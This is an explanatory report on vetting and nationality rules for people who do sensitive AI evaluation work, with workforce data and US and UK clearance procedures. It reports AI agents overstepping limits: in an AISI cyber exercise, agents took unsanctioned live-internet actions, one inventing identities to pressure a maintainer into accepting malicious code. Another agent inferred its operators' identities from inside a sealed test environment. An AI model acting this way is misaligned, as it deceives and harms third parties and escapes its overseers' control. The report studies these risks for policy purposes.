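# International Talent and Personnel Vetting in Sensitive AI Evaluation Work

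## What makes some AI evaluation work sensitive?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI model, usually to find out how capable it is or how well its safeguards hold. Testers give the model tasks, record what it does and score the results. Developers test their own models, and governments test models too, chiefly through the AI Security Institute (AISI) in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. Third-party evaluators, such as METR, SecureBio and Irregular, are organisations that test models but are neither the developer nor the developer's government.

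Most AI evaluation work needs no more secrecy than other software research. An evaluation is sensitive when it gives the tester access to an unreleased model, a model without safeguards, hazardous technical information, or model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The hazardous information mostly concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Employers want to know whom they can trust with such access, and many of the people able to do the work are foreign nationals.

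In security, an insider is anyone with authorised access who could misuse it, knowingly or not. Every member of an evaluation team is therefore an insider, and the term does not imply wrongdoing. Vetting means checking a person's background, contacts and conduct before they get access and while they have it. A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may have access to classified material up to a stated level. Vetting by an employer need not lead to a clearance, and some evaluation jobs require neither. Not every role at AISI needs national security vetting, according to its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

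### From first access to final report

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives enough dates to trace the testing from start to finish.

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to the model on 26 October, three weeks before the public release on 17 November. The testers had several versions of it. Some had the full production safeguards. One ran without the biological classifiers, separate filters that catch dangerous requests and answers. Another, which OpenAI has not released, had neither these filters nor the model's own safeguards on biology.

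Testers want models with reduced or no safeguards because a model that refuses a question about a pathogen may still be able to answer it. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that guardrails can hide a model's capabilities when testers have only the commercial product. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, and developers frequently supplied it with models whose safeguards they had reduced or removed. Testers therefore often have access to a model that would be more useful to a criminal than the version the developer sells.

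Outside testers seldom have a model's weights. They normally work through an API, a connection for sending requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) lists what third parties had received, to its authors' knowledge: API-level testing, "helpful-only" models (which lack training in refusal), the models' written reasoning, some non-public documents, one staff interview and private assurances from companies. An evaluator with deeper access, such as to log-probabilities (the model's numerical confidence in each possible next word), may be able to work out the model's size and architecture. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to a model's internal signals could even let someone reconstruct its weights, though they think APIs and on-site testing can reduce that risk.

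The next step is elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of the model. Testers try different prompts, supply software tools, allow more time, and sometimes fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data. AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 explains that its cyber testers had routinely given models open internet access and turned off the developers' cyber filters.

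Some AI evaluations can expose testers to hazardous information. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which the model searches real software and hardware for zero-days, which are flaws that a product's maker does not yet know about. A tester may learn of an exploitable flaw before anyone can fix it. In biology, the questions alone can be hazardous. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes the BioTIER benchmark, which consists of 542 prompts written by PhD-level experts and divided into three tiers of risk. The top tier covers topics that SecureBio thinks AI companies should restrict.

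Grading then requires a person or software that can tell a right answer from a wrong one. For a hard virology question, that means an answer key, and anyone who holds the key has the hazardous information even without using the model. Graders also want the developer to share the model's hidden instructions, how its filters work, and what the company's own tests found. Companies limit how much of this they share. In one case that Charnock and colleagues cite, OpenAI gave METR only an assurance that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

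SecureBio sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, four days into its evaluation and while still testing. An early version without the filters had rarely refused requests on a test about evading screening. OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and a public summary followed on 2 December. For a while, a small group of outsiders knew of a weakness in an unreleased flagship model. The weakness was modest, since every version with production safeguards refused throughout, but another evaluation could find a much worse one. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend redacting reports and binding evaluators with non-disclosure agreements.

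### Evaluation work that exposes none of this

Much evaluation work does not involve these assets. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) ran METR's capability tests on models that any customer can use. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark in November 2026 of 100 routine laboratory tasks that involve reading ordinary experimental data. AISI publishes many of its own tools, including dozens of evaluations in the Inspect Evals collection and a test of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

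The subject of a test is a poor guide to its sensitivity. OpenAI's laboratory benchmark covers biology but is harmless. AISI has written openly about SandboxEscapeBench, although its subject sounds alarming: it measures whether an AI agent can break out of the sealed environment meant to contain it. AISI has also compared the cyber skills of closed models with those of open-weight models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, whose weights need no guarding because anyone can download them. BioTIER is closer to being sensitive, but its lowest tier covers biology that SecureBio thinks everyone should benefit from, so a person could work on those prompts for months without seeing anything of interest to a weapons programme.

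### What an insider could do

| Asset | What a dishonest tester could do with it | Does an outside evaluator usually have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | Reveal its abilities to a competitor or a foreign state | Yes, for days or weeks, through an API |
| Version without safeguards | Get help with a cyberattack or a weapon | Often |
| CBRN questions, answers and transcripts | Pass hazardous information on | Yes, in CBRN tests |
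| Newly found software flaws | Use or sell them before the maker fixes them | In cyber tests on real products |
| Developer's methods and filter details | Help rivals copy them or attackers get round them | In part |
| Model weights | Keep a permanent copy of the model | Rarely |

Theft of the weights is probably the worst of these risks for a developer, because a copied model can't be recovered. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets as the top priority. An outside evaluator who works through an API has no weights file to steal, so misuse of the model itself is more likely. Charnock and colleagues give the example of a malicious evaluator who asks a helpful-only model for help with a cyberattack.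 A system that watches for stolen files would miss this. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a 2026 article on US export controls, recommends that AI companies log staff prompts to internal models and the models' responses.

Leaks of hazardous information matter to both developers and evaluators, but the damage depends on how easy the information already was to get. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices access to AI models with their safeguards on, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses. A leaked transcript on those subjects would add little, but the same can't be assumed of the narrow, highest-risk topics. A leak about a new software flaw does most of its harm before the maker issues a fix.

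Sabotaging a test result is the harm most specific to evaluators, because results are what they produce. An insider could make a dangerous model look safe without falsifying anything, by using weak prompts, allowing too little running time, or leaving out a tool the model needs. Charnock and colleagues note that results from ordinary query access are sensitive to the elicitation technique the evaluator picks, so a deliberately poor attempt would look much like an honest one that failed. They call it a false negative when a test misses a capability the model has. A developer that relies on that test may release the model. The best protection is probably for a second team to repeat the work, which takes time that evaluators seldom have.

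Sensitive information can leak by accident. Evaluators who review several companies can carry know-how from one to another without noticing. Leaks can also come through the model being tested. In April 2026, AISI reported that an AI agent inside one of its sealed test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and pieced together a timeline of some of its research.

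In July, AISI ran a cyber exercise with seven models, and in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and found no evidence of real-world harm. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

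AISI attributes the incident to the test's design and the agents' persistence, and does not suggest that an employee acted maliciously. Vetting would not have stopped it, but live monitoring and tighter control of internet access might have. AISI has since introduced both.

### Why access matters more than it did

The clearest change is in hacking. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had for the first time completed its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models broke into a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, without human help and with their cyber safeguards off. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the counts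 as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

This was a simulation, and Irregular's results are more mixed. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of Irregular's hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none of the hardest class. Still, a tester who abused an unsafeguarded model a year or two ago would have needed considerable skill to do much with it, and the December result suggests that the model can now supply much of that skill.

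The biological evidence is more mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest public randomised trial of AI help for novices in a real laboratory, in which mid-2025 models did not improve novices' performance as hoped. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the trial's transcripts and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Newer models gave better advice on their measure, so the trial's reassuring result may already be out of date. SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological capability when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra.

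### What each restriction costs

An employer can reduce these risks by limiting who does the work, but each limit also excludes some people able to do it. That loss matters more than it may seem because evaluations are so short. AISI's work on GPT-6.2 Astra before its launch took four days in mid-November, by Constantin's account. Outside evaluators of an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had less than a week, although the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. There isn't time to recruit and vet a virologist after the model arrives, so the test has to be done by someone who is already on the team and has permission. If nobody suitable has permission, the test either doesn't happen or is shallower, which can produce the same false negative as sabotage.

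Turning away a qualified person also does more harm for some tasks than for others. Many people can run a standard benchmark on an unreleased model, so losing one of them matters little. Far fewer can judge whether a model's advice on recovering a virus would work, or recognise a new kind of software exploit. A dishonest insider could do the most damage in these tasks, and replacements for them are probably also the hardest to find.

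## How international is the workforce, and who may be hired?

A citizens-only rule for sensitive evaluations could exclude few of the qualified people or most of them, depending on how many are citizens, and nobody seems to have counted. Several groups have counted where leading AI researchers come from, where they studied and where they work, and articles on AI policy often quote these figures as though they measured citizenship.

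A researcher who grew up and studied in Delhi, then moved to California and became an American citizen, is foreign-born and foreign-educated but is not a foreign national in the United States. A Chinese citizen who came to Boston at 18 for a bachelor's degree at MIT is a foreign national, but would be classed as American in a count based on first degrees. A woman from Ohio with an Oxford doctorate is foreign-educated, though she has only ever held an American passport.

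### Where leading AI researchers come from

The figure quoted most often, 70%, comes from *Voices of Innovation* (2023), a report by Sara Abdulla and Husanjot Chahal for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Among people who published AI papers from a US institution between 2010 and 2021, Abdulla and Chahal listed the 100 with the most papers, the 100 with the most citations, and the 100 with the highest h-index (a researcher with an h-index of 40 has 40 papers with at least 40 citations each). Many people were on more than one list, so the total was 217.

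They then searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles and biographies for signs that a person was born, went to high school or earned any degree outside the United States. At least 152 of the 217 (70%) met at least one of these criteria. China was the most common place of origin, with 50 people, followed by India (14), Britain (10) and Taiwan (9).

This definition is broad enough to include the woman from Ohio. Abdulla and Chahal left out anyone whose background was unclear, so the figure may be slightly low even by its own definition. But they make no claim about anyone's immigration status, and many of these people have probably become citizens since. Most were late in their careers or retired by 2022, and most of those from abroad had probably arrived before 2010. The 70% is good evidence that American AI research has relied heavily on people from elsewhere, but it is of little use for estimating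 how many of today's researchers a citizens-only rule would exclude.

According to VOA (2023), the National Foundation for American Policy found that 70% of graduate students in AI-related fields in the United States come from another country. This is easy to confuse with CSET's 70%. The foundation's figure is probably closer to a count of foreign nationals, since few students have had time to naturalise, but it describes students and not the staff of any laboratory.

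The other main source is a series of counts of authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The think tank MacroPolo began the series with the 2019 conference and repeated the count for the 2022 conference in *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). It took the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin. MacroPolo closed in 2025, and the series continues in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026). That report used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference. The Economist applied the same method in March 2026 to a random sample of 600 papers with almost 4,000 authors.

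*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a follow-up co-written by a member of the original team, also has figures for the earlier conferences, giving the shares of researchers working in each country in 2019 and 2022.

| Conference | Count | First degree from China | Working in the US | Working in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2019 | MacroPolo | 29% | 59% | 11% |
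| NeurIPS 2022 | MacroPolo | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | The Economist | 51% | 32% | 37% |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Carnegie Endowment | 57% | 34% | 41% |

The two counts for 2025 differ by six percentage points on the share of authors with a first degree from China. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large in a sample of 600 papers, so it may come from how each team treated authors whose education it couldn't trace. Carnegie also gives slightly different figures for 2022, with 46% in the United States and 27% in China, but neither difference changes the trend.

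For an American employer, the mix of people already in the country matters more than the worldwide figures. Sheehan and Zhuang found that in 2019, 31% of authors at US institutions had earned their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in Europe and India. The Economist found that by 2025, about 35% had earned it in China and about the same share in the United States. So roughly two thirds of authors working in the United States earned their first degree abroad.

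That figure is probably the best available stand-in for the foreign share of the American workforce, but it could be too high, because it includes naturalised citizens and Americans who studied abroad, or too low, because it leaves out foreigners who came as undergraduates. MacroPolo itself overlooks this when it says that 42% of top researchers in 2022 were "foreign nationals" working in a different country, since its method records universities, not citizenship.

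Naturalisation could make a large difference, because many of these people stay. Sheehan and Zhuang traced the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and worked at US institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions and ten had gone to Chinese ones. It is not known how many of the 87 now hold American passports. In a separate group of 152 foreign-born or foreign-educated researchers, CSET found that 87% still had a US affiliation in 2022.

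Conference authors may also differ from the staff of the companies that build the most advanced models. The Economist notes that Chinese academics have strong career reasons to present at NeurIPS, while much of America's best talent works in labs that publish little. It found that only 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, though the list of contributors includes marketing, design and leadership staff. According to a leaked staff list, half of the researchers at Meta's "superintelligence" lab were from China. Employers vary so much that a national average is not much use for estimating the make-up of any one of them.

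*The Global AI Talent Tracker*, "Version 3.0", says that 38% of top researchers took their first degree in China and that 72% of those now work in the United States. These widely repeated figures are best ignored, because the page appeared at an address that hosts MacroPolo's archived site even though MacroPolo had said in its farewell notice that it would publish no new work there. Just Security repeats both figures as MacroPolo's.

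The page's figures don't fit the other evidence. It says only 11% of China-educated researchers work in China, while Carnegie finds 69% and The Economist 68%. In the genuine 2019 data, 11% was the share of all top researchers who worked in China, so someone may have applied that old figure to China-educated researchers.

A survey avoids the need to infer researchers' origins from their degrees. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) polled 582 AI researchers on another subject, but also asked for their regions of origin and residence. Of the roughly 540 who answered both questions, 265 came from Asia, while only 98, of any origin, lived there. At least 167 of the 265 had therefore moved to another continent. That is a high rate of migration, though the respondents are not a census of the field, and region of origin does not establish citizenship.

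### Safety researchers and evaluators

Much less data is available for AI safety. MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, is an important source of recruits. MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in the field. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 intake, and it made about 120 offers. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* breaks down applicants and outcomes by gender and race, but not by nationality. The programme pays for a J-1 visa (an American visa for exchange visitors) for fellows who need one, so it clearly expects some to come from abroad, but it doesn't say how many do.

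Surveys of the field tend not to record citizenship. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics which country they mainly work in and how long they have worked on AI. An Indian citizen at a London institute would count under Britain.

No public breakdown of staff by nationality seems to exist for METR or for Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, and Just Security says company-level figures for the big AI developers are not public either. MATS could probably do the most to fill this gap, since it already collects personal data on a large pool of applicants and would only need to add a question about citizenship.

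For now, the wider figures can stand in for some jobs better than for others. An engineer who builds test environments for AI agents could just as easily publish at NeurIPS or work for a developer, so the conference counts are a reasonable rough guide to this part of the workforce. For such jobs, it's safe to assume that a citizens-only rule in the United States would exclude a substantial minority of good candidates, and possibly a majority.

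The same figures are nearly useless for virologists, chemists and people who write software exploits. These specialists come from other fields, which have their own migration patterns, and few of them publish at AI conferences. They are also the hardest people to replace in sensitive evaluations. The conference counts cannot describe the staff of a government institute either, because its hiring rules limit who can work there.

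### Who government institutes may hire

Of the large institutes, Britain's has the most open hiring rules, at least on paper. The AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical posts follow the ordinary civil service rules, which require Commonwealth citizenship, indefinite leave to remain, EU settled status or some other qualifying tie. The rules are looser for technical staff even though they are the ones who handle the models, probably because technical people are harder to find.

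Vetting also narrows the field. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advert for technical staff to work on controlling AI agents, requires a criminal record check and the baseline check for all civil servants. It states a strong preference for people eligible for a Counter Terrorist Check (CTC), the lowest level of national security vetting it mentions. CTC and the next level, Security Check (SC), usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Developed Vetting (DV), the most intensive level in common use, usually requires ten. A foreigner who has just arrived in Britain can therefore be offered a job in principle, but is at a disadvantage for any post where the manager wants a CTC.

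Nationality restrictions can be much tighter for work on chemistry and biology. In 2025 the AI Security Institute advertised a *Research Scientist* post in its chemical and biological team that required DV, and warned that the criteria for DV are "largely restricted to UK nationals". It said explicitly that this overrode its general policy on nationality. The duties were mostly to define what level of AI capability should cause concern, assess developers' own safety tests and advise on safeguards, so the restriction can apply even to people who don't spend all day running dangerous prompts. This was one advert, and other posts in the team may have had lower requirements.

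AI work on cyberattacks can be just as closed. In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised for a researcher to design and test AI-enabled hacking techniques in close collaboration with government. Applicants had to be eligible for DV and to give their current nationality, nationality at birth, town of birth, and where they had lived for the past ten years. The institute warned that former nationalities and foreign connections could also count against a candidate, so a naturalised British citizen could meet the formal requirements and still be rejected. The salary was £45,505 to £51,465, whereas AISI's technical packages run from £65,000 to £145,000.

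US federal civil service jobs generally require citizenship, and CAISI's advert for someone to lead its chemical and biological evaluations includes this condition. Candidates must also already hold a TS/SCI clearance, which gives access to top secret material and specially protected intelligence, because the job needs immediate access to classified information. Together, these conditions exclude all foreign virologists and most American ones. A job-board copy of CAISI's advert for a *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security*, who would attack AI agents to find their weaknesses, is also marked as open only to US citizens, with no sponsorship for H-1B visas (the main US visa for skilled workers).

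CAISI advertises posts of this kind under a special hiring power for occupations in which its parent agency, NIST, has a "severe shortage of candidates". That phrase appears in the notices for a specialist to evaluate CAISI's biological AI models, for its cyber team and for its frontier assessment team. The shortage has several possible causes, including federal pay, but the citizenship rule does shrink a pool that the agency considers too small.

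Citizenship isn't always enough, either. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that CAISI's director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days because White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job.

NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invites experts to express interest in federal jobs, but it also mentions guest researcher arrangements, which are the one other way in. NIST relies unusually heavily on visitors. Its two main campuses have about 3,360 employees and 4,140 visiting associates, according to Physics Today, and NIST researchers estimate that several hundred of these people are not US citizens.

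The position of foreign researchers at NIST became uncertain in early 2026. Managers told staff verbally, without publishing a policy, that these researchers could stay for no more than three years. The acting director, Craig Burkhardt, would have to approve each agreement personally, and people from countries that NIST considered high-risk, including China, Russia, Iran and Venezuela, would be reviewed first, by 31 March. According to Boulder Reporting Lab (2026), Burkhardt wrote to staff on 6 March that there was no explicit ban on any nationality and no fixed time limit, but that NIST was still reviewing its security rules. Some researchers whose contracts NIST had already shortened did not get their original end dates back.

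The EU's AI Office is part of the European Commission and hires under the Commission's staff rules. These require officials, temporary staff and contract staff to be nationals of one of the 27 member states, unless the Commission makes an exception. An Estonian biologist who has never lived in Belgium can apply on the same terms as a Belgian. A post that involves classified material may also require a security clearance, normally from the person's own government.

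Canada and Singapore have looser arrangements. Canada's federal public service gives preference to veterans, citizens and permanent residents when it advertises posts externally, but does not exclude other applicants. The Canadian AI Safety Institute also funds research through CIFAR, a research organisation outside the civil service. Singapore placed its AI Safety Institute inside Nanyang Technological University, which recruits internationally. It is unclear whether either country applies stricter rules to staff who handle dangerous models.

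| Institute and type of post | Who can apply | Residence or clearance |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, technical | Almost any nationality | Baseline check; CTC often preferred (usually 2+ years in Britain) |
| UK AISI, non-technical | Commonwealth citizens, settled residents and some others | Varies by post |
| UK AISI, chemical-biological post advertised in 2025 | In practice, mostly UK nationals | DV (usually 10+ years in Britain) |
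| US CAISI, chemical-biological lead | US citizens | Must already hold TS/SCI |
| US NIST, guest researcher | No explicit ban on any nationality | Security rules under review in March 2026 |
| EU AI Office, staff | EU nationals, unless the Commission makes an exception | Varies by post |
| Canada, federal public service | Preference for veterans, citizens and permanent residents | Varies by post |
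| Singapore AI Safety Institute | University recruitment | No published rule for sensitive tests known |

### A virologist two years after arrival

A hypothetical Indian virologist has spent her career studying how pathogens spread and now wants to test whether AI models give dangerous advice about them. She has no criminal record and no second passport. The work she can do depends heavily on the city she moved to two years ago.

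In London, she has just reached the usual residence threshold for CTC and SC. If she can also program, AISI could hire her for most of its technical posts, such as building general testing software, and sponsor her visa. As a Commonwealth citizen, she could also take a non-technical post if she has the right to work. A Brazilian or Chinese colleague would first need settled status or something equivalent. But she could not yet take a post like the one in the chemical and biological team, where her training as a virologist would matter most, because she is eight years short of the usual residence requirement for DV. She might still need British nationality after that.

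In Washington, she is unlikely to be eligible for any staff post at CAISI, and waiting for citizenship won't help much. CSET notes that Indian professionals whose applications for one common type of employment-based green card came up for review in November 2022 had waited at least 11 years. Citizenship normally takes another five years, so even at the 2022 pace she would wait at least 16 years from the day she applied, and the queue has been getting longer. She would then still need a clearance. A guest researcher agreement is possible, and India was not among the high-risk countries that Boulder Reporting Lab named, but a foreign guest is unlikely to get access to an unreleased model or a classified threat assessment.

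She could look for work at a private evaluator or AI developer in the United States, since no general rule reserves those jobs for citizens. Her access there would depend on export law, and the government can change its position quickly. In June 2026, it briefly cut off foreign staff at Anthropic from two of the company's models.

In Brussels, the AI Office could not ordinarily hire her as staff unless the Commission granted an exception. A contractor that does evaluation work for the Office might be able to hire her, depending on its contract. Her prospects are still better than in Washington, because Belgium usually allows people to apply for citizenship after five years of legal residence if they meet its language and work requirements. She could apply in three years, and as a Belgian citizen she would meet the Commission's nationality rule.

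All three governments would turn her down knowing little about her. London would reject her for the biological post mainly because she had not lived in the UK long enough for a full check. Washington and Brussels would reject her before anyone looked at her contacts, finances or conduct.

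## How do nuclear, defence and intelligence employers vet people?

The Indian virologist never reached the stage of a background check. In the United States, nearly everyone who does is a citizen, because a 1995 executive order reserves ordinary access to classified information for citizens. Naturalised citizens also qualify, and their cases are a good guide to how the system treats foreign ties.

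A hypothetical software engineer, born in Shanghai and a US citizen since 2019, wants a federal job testing AI models against classified intelligence on weapons programmes. Her parents still live in Shanghai, and she smoked cannabis at parties until two years ago.

### One applicant in the United States

The agency first rates the post for risk and sensitivity, which determines how deep the investigation goes. The *Federal Personnel Vetting Management Standards*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the federal personnel office issue jointly, require this rating for every post. Agencies are moving from five tiers of vetting to three: low risk, moderate risk (which includes Secret clearances) and high risk (which includes Top Secret). The engineer's post is in the high-risk tier.

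She can't apply for a clearance herself, so the agency has to sponsor her. She fills in Standard Form 86 (SF-86), a questionnaire of more than 100 pages about where she has lived and worked, her relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use, police record and some of her mental health history. Lying on it is a federal crime.

Paperwork mistakes delay vetting. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), investigators sent back 2.9% of cases between April and June 2026 for faults such as missing fingerprints, which took an average of 12.5 days to fix. The council, a group of senior officials in charge of vetting reform, is replacing the SF-86 and two other forms with one simpler questionnaire. Agencies collected only a few hundred of the new forms that quarter.

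The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out most federal background investigations and is responsible for 85% of national security clearance decisions, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025). Its investigators compare the engineer's answers with police, court, credit and FBI records. For a Top Secret clearance, they also interview her and people who know her, such as former colleagues and neighbours. It helps that she has spent the past decade in America, because investigators can't easily interview people in Shanghai.

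She may be able to start work before her vetting is finished. Once the most informative record checks are back, the agency can make a preliminary determination that lets her start, sometimes with temporary access to classified material. About 80% of new staff start this way, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), though only about half of agencies had supplied data. Because her parents are in Shanghai, she would probably wait longer than most for classified access.

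An adjudicator then decides whether to clear her, using the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called SEAD-4. The adjudicator must weigh the "whole person", including facts in her favour, under thirteen guidelines. These cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, handling of protected information, outside activities and computer use. Access must be clearly consistent with national security, and any doubt counts against the applicant.

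Each guideline pairs facts that raise a concern with facts that can mitigate it. These are some of the pairs most likely to matter to a researcher:

| Guideline | What can raise a concern | What can mitigate it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | Relatives or friends abroad through whom a foreign state could apply pressure | A country or relationship that makes a conflict unlikely; deep, long-standing ties to the United States |
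| Foreign preference | Hiding a foreign passport; taking a foreign government job | Foreign citizenship that comes only from birth or parents, with no sign of preference |
| Personal conduct | Lying on the form or to an investigator | Correcting the lie promptly, before anyone confronts the person with it |
| Finances | Unpaid debts; wealth with no known legal source | Hardship outside the person's control, handled responsibly |
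| Drugs | Any illegal use | Time since last use; a signed promise to abstain |
| Psychological conditions | Behaviour that casts doubt on judgement, even without a diagnosis | A treatable condition and consistent treatment |

Dual citizenship does not disqualify an American, and adjudicators may not draw a negative conclusion merely because someone has had counselling.

The engineer's cannabis use is her smaller problem, because two years have passed and she can sign a statement accepting that any future use would be grounds for losing her clearance. Leaving it off the form would harm her much more, because refusing to give truthful answers normally leads to rejection.

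Her parents are a harder problem. They live in China, which is known to target Americans for secrets, and the adjudicator has to consider that. She can point to her career, home and friends in America, but appeal judges at the Defense Department have long placed a heavy burden on applicants with close family in hostile countries. She would probably pass without much trouble if her parents lived in Canada.

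Foreign origin therefore still counts after naturalisation, but as a question about particular relatives, contacts and property, which the applicant can respond to. The adjudicator can approve her, approve her with a warning or special conditions, or refuse. A refusal comes with written reasons and a right to appeal, but courts rarely reconsider the merits.

If she passes, she enters continuous vetting. Automated systems check criminal, financial and other records for as long as she has the job, and she must report events such as foreign travel and new foreign contacts. When a check produces an alert, her agency decides whether it needs investigation and whether she should keep her access. Continuous vetting has replaced periodic reinvestigations, which happened about every five years. DCSA stopped offering them at the end of June 2026, with a few exceptions.

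The number of alert cases waiting for a follow-up investigation tripled in that quarter, from 9,000 to 27,000. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, reports that contractors have complained to DCSA about unresolved alerts. An employee with an open alert can stay in her current trusted post but may be unable to move to a new contract. The Performance Accountability Council rated its own progress on managing risk as "poor", citing delays to improvements in continuous vetting.

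### How long a clearance takes

Official figures for speed depend heavily on what they count. The most recent ones, in days, are:

| What the figure measures | Secret or moderate risk | Top Secret or high risk | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary determination, April to June 2026 | 11 | 24 | Performance Accountability Council |
| DCSA investigation only, all cases, April to June 2026 | 57 | 82 | Performance Accountability Council |
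| Whole process across government, fastest 90% of cases, January to March 2026 | 85 | 148 | Performance Accountability Council |
| Whole process for defence contractors, average of all cases, 2026 | 197 | 243 | ClearanceJobs, from DCSA data |

The targets for the whole process are 40 days for moderate-risk cases and 75 for high-risk ones, so even the fastest 90% take about twice the target time.

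For contractors, adjudication, which follows the investigation, takes up more than half of the wait for a clearance. A Top Secret case takes 20 days of paperwork, 97 of investigation and 126 of adjudication. For a Secret clearance, adjudication takes 117 of the 197 days. Hiring more investigators would therefore not shorten most of the wait.

Comparisons with earlier years need care because, until recently, agencies reported only the fastest 90% of cases. That method would cut the 82-day figure for high-risk investigations to 67 days. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that average times for first Top Secret clearances rose between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. They seem to have fallen since. The council's figure for high-risk cases fell from 220 days in summer 2025 to 148 in early 2026.

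The size of the backlog is less certain. The council's main report put DCSA's caseload at 121,000 investigations in the spring of 2026, while its supplement for the same quarter put it at more than 152,000. The 27,000 alert cases would explain most of the gap if only one total includes them, but neither document makes this clear. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) warned of significant reliability problems in clearance data, and this discrepancy looks like an example. Both council documents show the caseload rising again after a low point in the winter.

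These delays also affect government employers. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, had roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance in September 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

People who already have a clearance can move much faster. DCSA takes up to two days to approve a transfer within the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. That may be why CAISI wanted a head of chemical and biological evaluations who already held a TS/SCI clearance.

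### The British levels

British government employers use four main levels of vetting. The lowest, the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), is a check that all civil servants go through, though it is not formally a security clearance. It covers identity, the right to work, about three years of employment history and unspent criminal convictions.

The Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) adds a security questionnaire, a fuller criminal record check and a search of MI5's records. It is meant for people who work near public figures or at sensitive sites, or who handle material that terrorists would find useful. It does not give regular access to secret documents.

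Security Check (SC) does give that access, and adds a credit check. Developed Vetting (DV) is for people who need frequent, unsupervised access to Top Secret material. It adds a full review of the person's finances, enquiries with people who know them, and a long interview that can cover family, relationships, drinking, drugs and debts. The process is much like the engineer's in Washington.

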